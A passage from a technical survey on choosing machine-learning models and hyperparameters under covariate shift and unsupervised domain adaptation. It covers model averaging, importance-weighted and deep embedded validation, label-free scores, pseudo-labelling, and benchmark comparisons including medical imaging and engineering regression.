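All these criteria pick one candidate, and a small change in the data can change the pick. Zhang and colleagues instead average the fits for exponents between 0 and 1. Give the fit with exponent $\gamma_m$ a share $v_m$, where the shares are non-negative and sum to 1, and write $\hat\theta(v)=L(v)y$ for the averaged coefficients. The shares minimise

$$\big(\hat\theta(v)-\hat\theta_1\big)^\top\hat\Sigma_T\big(\hat\theta(v)-\hat\theta_1\big) + \phi\,\hat\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_TL(v)L_1^\top\big).$$

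The squared distance is the average disagreement between the averaged model and the fully weighted fit on the target inputs, so it favours full correction. The trace measures the noise common to both and usually favours exponents near 0. When $\phi=2$ and one candidate has the whole share, the criterion equals the estimator of Sugiyama and Müller plus a constant. Finding the shares is a quadratic programme that standard software solves quickly.

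Averaging can reduce the constant model's error. With 110 points, the target excess error is 0.283 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.256 at $\gamma=1$, but averaging the two fits with weights of 43% and 57% lowers it to 0.221. A single exponent of 0.72 would do equally well because the model has only one coefficient. With several coefficients, averaging can produce fits that no single exponent can.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the model is misspecified, the ratio of their average's excess target error to that of the best possible average of the same candidates converges to 1. The best possible average is at least as good as the best single exponent. The proof requires that the importance weights be bounded and that errors in estimating them be negligible compared with the lowest attainable excess error.

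If the model is correctly specified, unweighted least squares is the best candidate, so the shares should concentrate on $\gamma=0$. A fixed $\phi=2$ does not guarantee this, but a $\phi$ that grows with the sample size does under further conditions. Setting $\phi=\log n$ can meet the requirements of both results.

In simulations with six inputs, the linear model left out cubic terms and an interaction that were in the true relation. Unweighted least squares did well with few observations and much noise, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. Averaging with $\phi=\log n$ stayed competitive throughout. In a second set of simulations with a correct model, the average share on $\gamma=0$ rose towards 1 as the sample grew from 25 to 1,600, but more slowly when the shift was large.

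### The birth-weight comparison

The births study also covers these methods. The table gives each method's gap to the best method in the same run, averaged over 1,000 runs, in squared kilograms multiplied by 100. Each column corresponds to a number of labelled births.

| Method | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, $\phi=\log n$ | 1.03 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Averaging, $\phi=2$ | 1.07 | 0.237 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
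| IWCV | 1.10 | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| Unweighted least squares | 1.12 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Averaging by the Akaike-type score | 1.15 | 0.252 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Akaike-type selection | 1.27 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Full weighting | 1.42 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.099 |

Averaging with $\phi=\log n$ had the smallest gap at every sample size. Its lead over unweighted least squares was only 0.0009 squared kilograms with 50 births and 0.0004 with 200, and the table has no standard errors.

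Shimodaira's Akaike-type rule did worse than unweighted least squares with 50, 100 and 150 labelled births, and better only with 200. A shift-aware criterion can therefore do worse than ignoring the shift. The likely cause is the small sample, since the model has 20 inputs and an intercept, and so at least 21 coefficients. With 50 observations, normally distributed inputs and no weights, the optimism would be $1.17\sigma^2$, but the large-sample correction is $0.84\sigma^2$. The shortfall is probably larger for fits with higher exponents on the weights, because they rely on fewer observations, so the rule would tend to choose too much weighting.

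The two Akaike-type rows use the same scores and differ only in whether they select one exponent or average over all of them. Averaging had the smaller gap at all four sample sizes, the study's most direct evidence that averaging itself helps. Clipping the largest tenth of the weights hardly helped the fully weighted fit, whose gap with 50 births stayed at 1.42.

The criteria differ mainly in what they assume:

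| Criterion | Loss | Model | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimodaira | Log-likelihood | Smooth, few parameters for the sample size; may be misspecified | Accurate; large weights inflate the correction |
| Iba and Yano | Log-likelihood | Bayesian; the posterior need not be normal | Accurate; known in the experiments |
| Sugiyama and Müller | Squared error | Linear regression; exactly unbiased only if correct | Needed for the fully weighted reference fit |
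| Cao and colleagues, weighted | Squared error | Linear, many variables, coefficients that die away; may be misspecified | Capped; some power has a finite target average |
| Cao and colleagues, unweighted | Squared error | The same, but correctly specified | None; fast rate needs a moderate shift |
| Xu and Tibshirani | Any | Parametric and close to the truth at the test inputs | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, averaging | Squared error | Linear, fixed number of coefficients | Bounded and accurately estimated |
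| IWCV | Any | Any | Accurate, and not so variable that noise decides |

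## Selecting deep networks when the target data have no labels

Importance-weighted cross-validation needs weights that are accurate and not too variable. For images and text, weights computed on the raw inputs are usually neither. If the 150,528 input values of a 224 by 224 colour image were independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each shifted by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight would be about 3.4 million. A million labelled source images would have an effective sample size of less than one target image. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the exact figure would differ, but tiny differences still add up across many pixels.

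Often the source and target data do not overlap at all. In VisDA, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images come from photographs and video. Few renderings could pass for photographs, so there are almost no relevant source losses to weight up. You et al. tried computing the weights from the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels, but weighted validation still picked a model that classified only 54.7% of target images correctly, compared with 66.4% for ordinary source validation and 72.6% for selection with target labels.

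Many networks for such problems also train on the unlabelled target inputs, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation. They minimise

$$\text{loss on labelled source data} + \tau \times \text{difference between source and target features}.$$

The features are the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from an input. Some methods compare the averages or covariances of the source and target features. Others train a second network to tell the two apart, and train the main network to make that task harder.

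The user has to choose the adaptation strength $\tau$. If it is too low, training makes little use of the target data, and if it is too high, the features lose the information that distinguishes the classes. Source validation tends to favour weak adaptation, because the second term competes with the fit to the source labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) reports that most papers in the field choose their settings with target labels, which a user would not have. The user also has to choose the number of training steps, so each checkpoint (a saved state of a network) is a separate candidate.

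### Deep embedded validation

You and colleagues proposed weighting in the feature space instead of the input space. Their method, deep embedded validation, dates from 2019. Adaptation makes source and target features more alike, so weights computed from the features should vary less. The method scores each candidate as follows:

1. Set aside part of the labelled source data before training, and train the network on the rest and on the unlabelled target inputs.
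2. Compute the network's features for the source training inputs, the held-out source inputs and the target inputs.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the source training features from the target features.
4. Turn the classifier's output for each held-out source input into an importance weight, using Bayes' rule and the two sample sizes.
5. Multiply each held-out loss by its weight, average the results, and subtract a control variate based on the fact that the weights should average 1.

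You et al. tested the method with one adaptation algorithm per data set, varying the learning rate and one or two other settings. The table gives the selected networks' accuracy on the target data, in per cent.

| Selection method | VisDA | Office-31 (six tasks) | Digits (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Weighted validation, pretrained features | 54.7 | 83.7 | – |
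| Deep embedded validation | 72.4 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| Target labels | 72.6 | 88.2 | 94.5 |

Without the control variate, the accuracy on VisDA was 70.2%.

Each candidate network has its own features and therefore its own importance weights, so the noise that cancels between candidates with shared weights does not cancel here. The control variate matters more in this case because it corrects each candidate separately when its weights do not average 1.

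The control variate can also cause trouble. Its coefficient is a covariance divided by the variance of the weights, and successful adaptation makes that variance small. Musgrave and colleagues found that the scores could become extremely large. In their modified version, they divide the weights by the largest one and then shift them so that they average exactly 1. The control variate is then zero, and the score becomes

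$$\text{average source loss} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, L)}{\text{largest weight}}.$$

The covariance is the estimated shift bias, so if the largest weight is 20, the score includes only a twentieth of that estimate. The modified version is therefore close to plain source validation, which probably explains why it beat the original on the two image collections where source validation did well.

### What happens when features discard information

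The estimate that You et al. call unbiased is unbiased only if covariate shift holds for the features. This assumption can fail for the features even when it holds for the raw inputs, because a network may give the same features to inputs that need different predictions.

Suppose there are two types of input, A and B. Type A makes up 80% of the source data and 20% of the target data. The output is class 1 for 90% of type A and 30% of type B, in both source and target. One network gives the two types different features and predicts the more common class for each. The other gives both types the same features and always predicts class 1. The table shows the scores with unlimited data.

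| Network | Error on A | Error on B | Source error | Deep embedded validation | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A and B apart | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Merges A and B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

For the first network, the weights are 0.25 for type A and 4 for type B, and the score equals the target error. For the second network, the classifier cannot distinguish source features from target features, so every weight is 1 and the score equals the source error. Deep embedded validation picks the second network, even though its target error is more than twice that of the first, while ordinary source validation picks the first.

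Strong adaptation encourages this kind of merging because it removes whatever distinguishes source from target. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as aiming to make source and target features similar while keeping enough information for prediction. The alignment term enforces only the similarity, and the source loss preserves only information that matters for source predictions.

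### Scores from target predictions and features

Several other scores use no source losses. The simplest is the average entropy of the network's predictions on target inputs. For predicted class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The analyst picks the network with the lowest average, assuming that accurate networks are also confident. But a network that confidently assigns every input to the same class also has a low average entropy.

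A score called InfoMax guards against this. It takes the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the network uses all the classes about equally, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. A higher score is better. The table shows both scores for a target with two equally common classes.

| Network | Average entropy | InfoMax | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 80% to one class, and is right 80% of the time | 0.500 | 0.193 | 20% |
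| Gives 99% to class 1 for every input | 0.056 | 0 | 50% |
| Gives 99% to the wrong class for every input | 0.056 | 0.637 | 100% |

InfoMax rules out the second network but ranks the third highest. Neither score uses labels, so neither can detect that a network has swapped two classes.

A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but unequal classes are common. The AIBL brain scans used in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) come from 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 477 without it. A confident and perfectly accurate classifier would have an InfoMax score of 0.41 on these data. A confident classifier that diagnosed half of the people with Alzheimer's would score 0.69, although it would be wrong about at least 36% of all the people. Musgrave and colleagues proposed another score, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of target predictions. It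 also rewards confident and varied predictions and has the same weakness.

Soft neighbourhood density uses the features instead. It compares each target input's features with those of every other target input, converts the similarities into probabilities, and averages their entropy. A high value means each input has many close neighbours, which can be a sign of compact classes. With 1,000 target inputs, a network that sorts them perfectly into ten tight, well-separated groups of 100 gets an entropy of about 4.6. A network that gives every input the same features gets 6.9, the highest possible value, even though it can only predict one class. In the comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, this score was consistently the worst.

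They also proposed grouping the features with a standard clustering algorithm and measuring how well the groups match the predicted classes. This rules out some poor networks, but a network that consistently gives whole groups the wrong label scores as well as one that labels them correctly. The groups may also reflect something other than the class, such as which scanner took the image.

### Agreement between candidates

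If no single score is reliable, the candidates' combined predictions might serve as a reference. Ensemble-based validation averages the candidates' predictions on each target input and picks the candidate that agrees most with the average. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) used this method alongside InfoMax to choose a classifier's settings, and *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes it as estimating each model's accuracy against the ensemble's predictions.

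The method works when the candidates make different mistakes. If seven of ten candidates confuse the same two classes, the average prediction probably does too, and the method penalizes a candidate that correctly tells them apart.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, build the reference more selectively. They trained nine adaptation algorithms per task and saved 150 checkpoints of each. They then used each of thirteen label-free scores to pick one checkpoint per algorithm, for 117 picks in total. They averaged the predictions of the picked checkpoints to get a reference class for each target input, and selected the checkpoint that best matched these reference classes, giving each class equal weight.

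On seven tasks with brain scans and chest X-rays, the selected networks had an average accuracy of 84.5%. Selecting with the best single score gave 81.5%, and selecting with target labels gave 90.8%. The method therefore closed about a third of the gap, though single scores did better on two of the tasks. Averaging all the checkpoints without nominations gave 83.0%, so the nominations contributed only half of the improvement.

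One of the seven tasks was to train on an X-ray collection called LDD and predict on another called CRD. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, by the same researchers, tested the opposite direction and used the nominees' averaged predictions directly. These were right only 55.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network chosen by the best single score was right 74.9% of the time, and the best available network was right 82.9% of the time. Picking the candidate closest to the average would probably have done badly as well.

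### Labels guessed by an auxiliary model

Another approach is to guess the missing target labels with a model that plays no other part in the selection. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, proves a guarantee for this approach. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source data into two halves.
2. Fit the candidates to the first half, one for each ridge penalty.
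3. Fit an auxiliary model to the second half with a very small penalty, and use it to guess the outputs of the target inputs.
4. Select the candidate whose predictions are closest to the guesses, on average, over the target inputs.

Wang illustrates it with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. Five sixths of the source inputs lie in the lower half of the interval, and five sixths of the target inputs lie in the upper half. With 250 training observations, the excess errors were:

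| Penalty | Source excess error | Target excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

Validation on source data selects the middle penalty, but the smallest penalty works best on the target data. An auxiliary model trained on another 250 labelled observations was used to guess labels for 500 target inputs. Selecting with these guessed labels led to a model comparable to the one chosen with noiseless target outputs, even though the auxiliary model fit the noise too closely to predict well.

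The guess can still rank candidates well because its errors can largely cancel in the comparison. Let $e$ be the error of the guess at a target input, and let $a$ and $b$ be the predictions of two candidates. The guess changes the difference between their squared errors by $-2e(a-b)$. When averaged over inputs, errors that vary in sign mostly cancel, but a bias in the same direction as $a-b$ does not. Wang therefore recommends a small penalty, which reduces bias but adds noise.

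In the two-kinds ridge example, a biased auxiliary model can lead to a worse choice of penalty. Suppose both coefficients are 1 and the 110 points are split into halves, each with 50 points of kind 1 and 5 of kind 2. An auxiliary model with no penalty gives guesses that are right on average, and the expected score is lowest at a penalty of 0.04, which is best for the target. An auxiliary model with a penalty of 0.3 shrinks the second coefficient to a quarter of its true value on average, and nothing in its output shows that its guesses are wrong. The expected score is then lowest at a penalty of about 0.45, which raises the target excess error from 0.29 to 0.69.

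With no penalty, the guess for each kind is the average held-out output of that kind. If the target sample has the true proportions, scoring candidates against these guesses ranks them exactly as weighted validation on the same held-out half would. The method removes the need to estimate weights, but it is still subject to the noise that comes from having so few observations of kind 2.

Wang's guarantee holds with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors. It says that the selected candidate's target excess error is at most

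$$\text{the lowest excess error of any candidate} + \frac{1}{n_*} + \frac{1}{n_T},$$

where $n_T$ is the number of target inputs and $n_*$ is the number of labelled target observations that the source data are worth. Formally, $n_*$ is the largest $t \le n$ for which $t\,\Sigma_T$ is no larger than $n\,\Sigma_S$ plus a constant in every direction, where $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ contain the average squares and products of the kernel's features. In the two-kinds example, the 110 source observations are worth about 12 or 13. If no importance weight exceeds $B$, $n_*$ is at least $n/B$, and the method's error then matches the lower bound of Ma and colleagues, though the analyst never has to know $B$.

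The guarantee covers some cases where importance weights do not exist. For example, if the source inputs are spread evenly over an interval and every target input is the same point, 10,000 source observations are about as useful as 100 target observations, up to constants. The main condition is that the kernel's family contains the true function. If it does not, the auxiliary model can be badly wrong where source data are scarce, and the candidates are likely to make the same errors.

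*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* extends the guarantee to logistic and Poisson regression, and warns against rounding guessed probabilities to definite classes. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.7 and the auxiliary model predicts exactly that. If the analyst rounds the guess to class 1, a candidate that predicts 0.99 has a log loss of 0.01 and one that predicts 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. If the analyst keeps the guess at 0.7, the losses are 1.39 and 0.61, so the analyst correctly selects the second candidate.

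The paper also calculates how many target inputs the method needs. Under its smoothness assumptions, with 10,000 source observations, the method needs about 464 target inputs when the shift is mild and about 22 when it is severe. Fewer are enough under a severe shift because the error is already so large that more target inputs would hardly reduce it. Neither paper's guarantee covers deep networks.

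### How the criteria compare in benchmarks

Musgrave and colleagues made the first very large comparison in 2022. They trained ten adaptation algorithms with 100 settings each on 31 image tasks, producing a million checkpoints. They then measured how well each score ranked the checkpoints by target accuracy. Source validation accuracy ranked them best for six of the ten algorithms, and the team's own clustering score was best for three.

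A good ranking did not ensure a good choice. On the 12 DomainNet126 tasks, source validation ranked the starting point first for all six of those algorithms, so each ended with the accuracy of the unadapted network. For DANN, one of the six, selection with target labels gave an average accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 50.3% for the unadapted network. On a task that moves from plain handwritten digits to digits on varied backgrounds, the unadapted network had an accuracy of 57.6%. For another algorithm on this task, the clustering score picked checkpoints that averaged 24.8%, while selection with target labels would have given an average of 63.3%.

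*SIMSHIFT* tests regression instead of classification. Setinek and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate slow physical simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. The input parameters completely determine each simulation's result, so covariate shift holds exactly. But the source and target parameter ranges don't overlap, so source losses can help predict target losses only if the networks' errors carry over from one range to the other.

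The main results look encouraging. For the best architecture on each task, the table gives the error of the best pairing of adaptation algorithm and label-free criterion.

| Task | Unadapted network | Best label-free pairing | Best with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.262 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Electric motor | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
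| Heatsink | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.348 |

However, Setinek and colleagues needed target errors to identify the best pairing, so an analyst without labels could not have known which one to use. The full results for one architecture on hot rolling show how much the choice matters. The unadapted network's error was 0.262.

| Adaptation algorithm | Deep embedded validation | Weighted validation | Source validation | Target labels |
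|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.885 | 0.509 | 0.555 | 0.195 |
| CMD | 1.934 | 0.294 | 1.031 | 0.209 |
| DARE-GRAM | 1.189 | 0.224 | 0.304 | 0.209 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.214 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.197 |

When target labels were used to select networks, every algorithm improved on the unadapted network. The label-free criteria led to an improvement in only four of twelve cases, and deep embedded validation was the worst of the three for every algorithm. Results varied widely between the four random seeds, so some of the averages reflect a few very bad runs. For a second architecture, deep embedded validation picked networks with errors between 1.4 and 1.6 for three of the algorithms, compared with 0.305 for the unadapted network.

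Selection can reduce the average error while increasing the error in the quantity an engineer cares about. In the sheet metal task, the best label-free pairing cut the average error over all outputs by about a quarter, but its error in the stress along the sheet's centre line, an important measure in practice, rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

The largest recent successor is the August 2026 benchmark in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, which tests 13 label-free criteria on over 80,000 checkpoints, covering ten algorithms and eleven medical tasks. It also uses each criterion to choose between algorithms, as a hospital would have to. Networks selected by the best criterion for each task averaged 78.2% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for oracle selection, and the largest gap was 10.6 points. The gap would be larger in practice, because finding the best criterion for each task required target labels.

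No criterion was reliable across tasks and algorithms. On one retinal imaging task, the score based on singular values had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. On a brain-scan task, source validation had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm, but −0.04 when the researchers pooled the top checkpoints of every algorithm. On the same task, InfoMax picked an adapted network with 76.2% accuracy, while its pick among the unadapted checkpoints had 84.2%.

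Some of these failures are not evidence against the criteria as methods for covariate shift. About 44% of the people in the labelled scans for the AIBL task have Alzheimer's disease, compared with 14% in AIBL itself, and the disease causes the changes in the scans. That looks more like label shift, which neither weighted validation nor deep embedded validation is designed to handle.

Xiong and colleagues also tried labelling a few target images and choosing the checkpoint that did best on them. With 25 labelled brain scans, and 5% of the target validation images labelled in the other tasks, the average accuracy was 79.5%. That is slightly better than using the best label-free criterion for each task, which would require knowing in advance which criterion that is.

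## Testing whether the selection worked

To judge whether a selection rule worked, an analyst has to compare the selected model's target error with those of the rejected candidates. The selected model's error is not enough by itself, since it may be low because every candidate was good, or high because none was. The usual measure is regret, the selected model's target error minus the lowest target error of any candidate.

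### Measuring regret

A fair evaluation has five steps:

1. Give the selection rule the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs, and lock away a labelled target sample until the selection is final.
2. Include an untuned baseline, such as default settings, among the candidates.
3. Apply the rule, then use the target labels to compute the regret of the selected candidate and of the baseline.
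4. Repeat with several random seeds, redrawing the data split and the candidate settings each time.
5. Repeat at several strengths of shift, including none.

A rule is worth using only if its regret is lower than the baseline's.

Testing at a single strength of shift can mislead, so the table gives the regret in the two-kinds ridge example as the share of kind 2 in the target grows. The candidates are the five penalties and the rule of always predicting zero. The figures use expected scores, which leave out sampling noise.

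| Rule | Kind 2 is 1/11 of target (no shift) | Kind 2 is 1/2 | Kind 2 is 10/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use least squares | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.177 |
| Source validation | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Always predict zero | 0.971 | 0.513 | 0.085 |

An analyst who tested only the even mix would conclude that source validation is as good as oracle selection.

Seeds matter because the search for settings is random, so a method can win by luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. The spread across runs is also worth reporting, because an average gain can hide losses in individual runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, compared a new selection rule with plain source validation in 540 training runs.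 The new rule raised average target accuracy by 0.08 points but lowered accuracy in 118 runs, and in 76 of those by at least one point.

Measured regret is slightly too high on average, because the lowest of many measured errors tends to be too low. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the labelled target sample to pick the oracle's candidate and the other half to measure errors.

Oracle selection is a reference point, and researchers who tune with it and report the result as performance on new data overstate what a user would get. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap in test accuracy between oracle and source-based selection to measure possible leakage from the test data. It recommends testing on several target data sets, because it is harder to fit settings to all of them at once. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities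 from sensor data, reports results under both selection methods.

An analyst who can label a few target inputs can compare two classifiers by labeling only those on which their predictions differ, since inputs that both assign to the same class can't show which is more accurate. If the selected model and the baseline predict different classes on 10% of target inputs and the selected model is 3 percentage points more accurate, a sample of about 440 target inputs makes the measured gap twice its standard error. Only about 44 of those inputs need labels.

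An analyst without target labels can still test a selection rule by creating a shift within the labelled source data, along the variable expected to change.

### An engineering benchmark with three levels of shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis did this for seven public data sets in their October 2026 paper, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. For each one, they chose a variable along which conditions change in practice.

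| Data set | Output | Hard shift, from source to target |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Cured up to 28 days → cured longer |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% → 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Lower speeds → higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a gas turbine | Up to 21 knots → 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | One fault type → engines with a further fault type |
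| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December → after it |

The unshifted test holds out a random 30% of the source. For the mild shift, each record in most data sets enters the source with a probability that falls as the shift variable rises, from 82% at one standard deviation below the average to 18% at one above. The remaining records form the target, so both samples cover the full range of the shift variable.

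Each of the 12 methods predicts an interval that should contain the true output 95% of the time. They include Gaussian processes, Bayesian and ensemble neural networks, tree methods, and conformal methods, which widen a model's intervals by an amount learned from held-out source data. Lawal and colleagues score each method by the width of its interval, plus 40 times the distance from the output to the nearer end if the output falls outside. An interval of width 10 scores 10 if it contains the output and 50 if it misses by 1.

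All tuning used only source data. For most methods, each run fitted eight random settings to 80% of the source training records, scored them on the other 20%, and refitted the best one on all the records. The candidates always included the default settings. The experiments also included a run that used the defaults throughout, and they used five seeds.

They then checked whether the improvement over the defaults on the source validation records predicted the improvement on the test data. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

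| | Unshifted | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of validation gain and test gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Cases in which the tuned model beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Each column covers 280 combinations of method, data set and seed. Even without a shift, the gain on the validation records only weakly predicted the gain on new data. Some methods still benefited clearly, and the median score of one tree method improved by 14%. Under hard shift, the median change was zero for most methods. Tuning sometimes kept the defaults and left the score unchanged, so the 49% does not mean that tuning did harm in the other 51% of cases.

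The averages hide large changes in both directions, and the clearest come from the choice of kernel for a Gaussian process. This method predicts from the training outputs at similar inputs, and the kernel sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The default kernel produces very smooth functions, and two alternatives allow rougher ones. On the naval data, source validation chose a rougher kernel in all five runs. The conformal Gaussian process's intervals contained every target output with the default kernel but only 54% after tuning, and the score, where lower is better, rose by 419%. On the energy data, tuning the kernel raised coverage from 25% to 72% and improved the score by 60%.

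The selection rule was the same in both cases. Source records can be used to find which kernel fits best between the observed inputs, but not how quickly similarity should fall beyond them. The default was not a safe choice either, because with it the plain Gaussian process gave correct but useless intervals on the naval data, twice as wide as the entire range of the output.

The hard shifts mix two problems. In the first five data sets of the table, source and target do not overlap. In the turbofan and air-quality data, the inputs overlap widely but the relation between input and output changes, because of the new fault in the turbofan data and winter conditions and sensor ageing in the air-quality data. Importance weights cannot fix either. The correlation of 0.04 is therefore evidence against trusting source validation outside the source's range. It is only weak evidence about weighted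 validation under covariate shift with overlap, which the benchmark did not test for choosing settings.

One of the 12 methods uses importance weights to adjust its intervals, and it returns no answer when the weighted source records cannot support a finite interval. Under mild shift on the energy data, its effective sample size was 12 and it returned no answer for 54% of target inputs. On the six data sets where the exact weights are known, it returned no answer for 28% of inputs with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. On those six, the shortage of relevant source records limited the method more than errors in the weights did.

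The air-quality data also show that source validation can give little warning of a later drop in coverage. Lawal and colleagues trained on hours before December. In one run, the Gaussian process's intervals contained at least 93% of the outputs in held-out hours from before December, but between 69% and 74% in each month from December to March.

Splitting validation data carelessly makes the problem worse. Dividing the turbofan records at random, so that cycles of the same engine fell on both sides of the split, made conformal intervals 10% to 30% narrower and reduced their coverage of new engines by 2 to 6 points, even without a shift. Records of an engine the model has already seen are easier to predict. If a model will be used on new engines, patients or sensors, all the records from each one should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

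The benchmark is a limited test of selection because it compares tuned settings with defaults, which shows whether tuning helped but not how far the chosen settings were from the best candidate. It also uses only one strength of shift, a mild one, and three of the seven data sets come from simulators. It scores intervals, and settings chosen for squared error might carry over better or worse.

### Validation on held-out domains

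Source data often come from several domains, meaning groups of records collected under different conditions, such as different hospitals. The differences between these domains can stand in for the unknown difference between source and target. In leave-one-domain-out validation, an analyst with data from hospitals A, B and C fits a model with each setting on A and B and scores it on C, then repeats this with B held out and again with A held out. The analyst chooses the setting with the best average score and refits the model on all three hospitals.

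This method needs neither importance weights nor target inputs. It can also account for changes in the distribution of the output given the input, if they occur among the source domains. It assumes that the target is like another draw from the population that produced those domains, so results from three hospitals in one city provide little evidence about performance at a hospital abroad. Each fit also uses fewer domains than the final model, which can favour settings suited to less varied data.

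A simpler version reserves one domain for validation, which leaves less data to fit the model. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compares this with validation data pooled from all the training domains. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading pattern in the reserved domain is between its strengths in the training and test domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the standard comparison, testing nine algorithms on seven image collections. For each collection, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the domain left out. One algorithm was ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled source data. The others are designed to learn features that carry over to new domains. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and used three different methods to pick one. The table gives average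 target accuracy in per cent; the last column leaves out the Colored MNIST collection.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Range over nine algorithms | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 65.5–67.2 | 69.5 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 61.1–64.7 | 68.7 |
| Target labels (oracle) | 68.9 | 68.2–69.4 | 70.7 |

The selection rule mattered more than the algorithm in this comparison. Under any one rule, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, while changing the rule changed ordinary training's accuracy by 5.1 points.

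Much of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial collection of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, changing the selection rule changes ordinary training's accuracy by 2.0 points, and the nine algorithms differ by 1.9 points under source validation, so the choice of rule and the choice of algorithm matter about equally. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, reached 51.8% accuracy with source validation and 70.2% with oracle selection. Ordinary training reached 52.0% and 58.5%. A researcher who tuned the new algorithm with target labels and the baseline without them would report a gain of 18 points, although the new algorithm is slightly less accurate than the baseline when both use source validation.

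Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

Two studies from 2026 revisit these findings. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They compared nine methods under one selection rule, source validation over the default settings and ten random ones, and retrained each winner with two more seeds. In sentiment analysis, the best method had an accuracy of 66.6%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training. In diagnosing motor faults it had 78.2%, compared with 69.9%. A method called MBCD was best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, and came last on motor faults. The differences between algorithms can therefore be large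 on one task, but they are a poor guide to the next. (What the paper calls an oracle is a network trained on target data, so its lead over the other methods is not a measure of regret.)

Liu and colleagues instead compared two selection rules, plain source validation and leave-one-domain-out validation, for two algorithms on two of the image collections. They chose each checkpoint using only the held-out score.

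| Algorithm and collection | Accuracy, source validation | Accuracy, leave one out | Calibration error, source validation | Calibration error, leave one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, OfficeHome | 65.8 | 65.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary training, TerraIncognita | 46.2 | 46.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 |
| VREx, OfficeHome | 57.6 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| VREx, TerraIncognita | 40.5 | 39.9 | 26.2 | 22.4 |

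Accuracy was nearly the same under both rules, in line with the 2020 results outside Colored MNIST. In all four cases, networks chosen on held-out domains had lower calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The held-out scores required 216 additional training runs, so the method takes a lot of compute for large networks.

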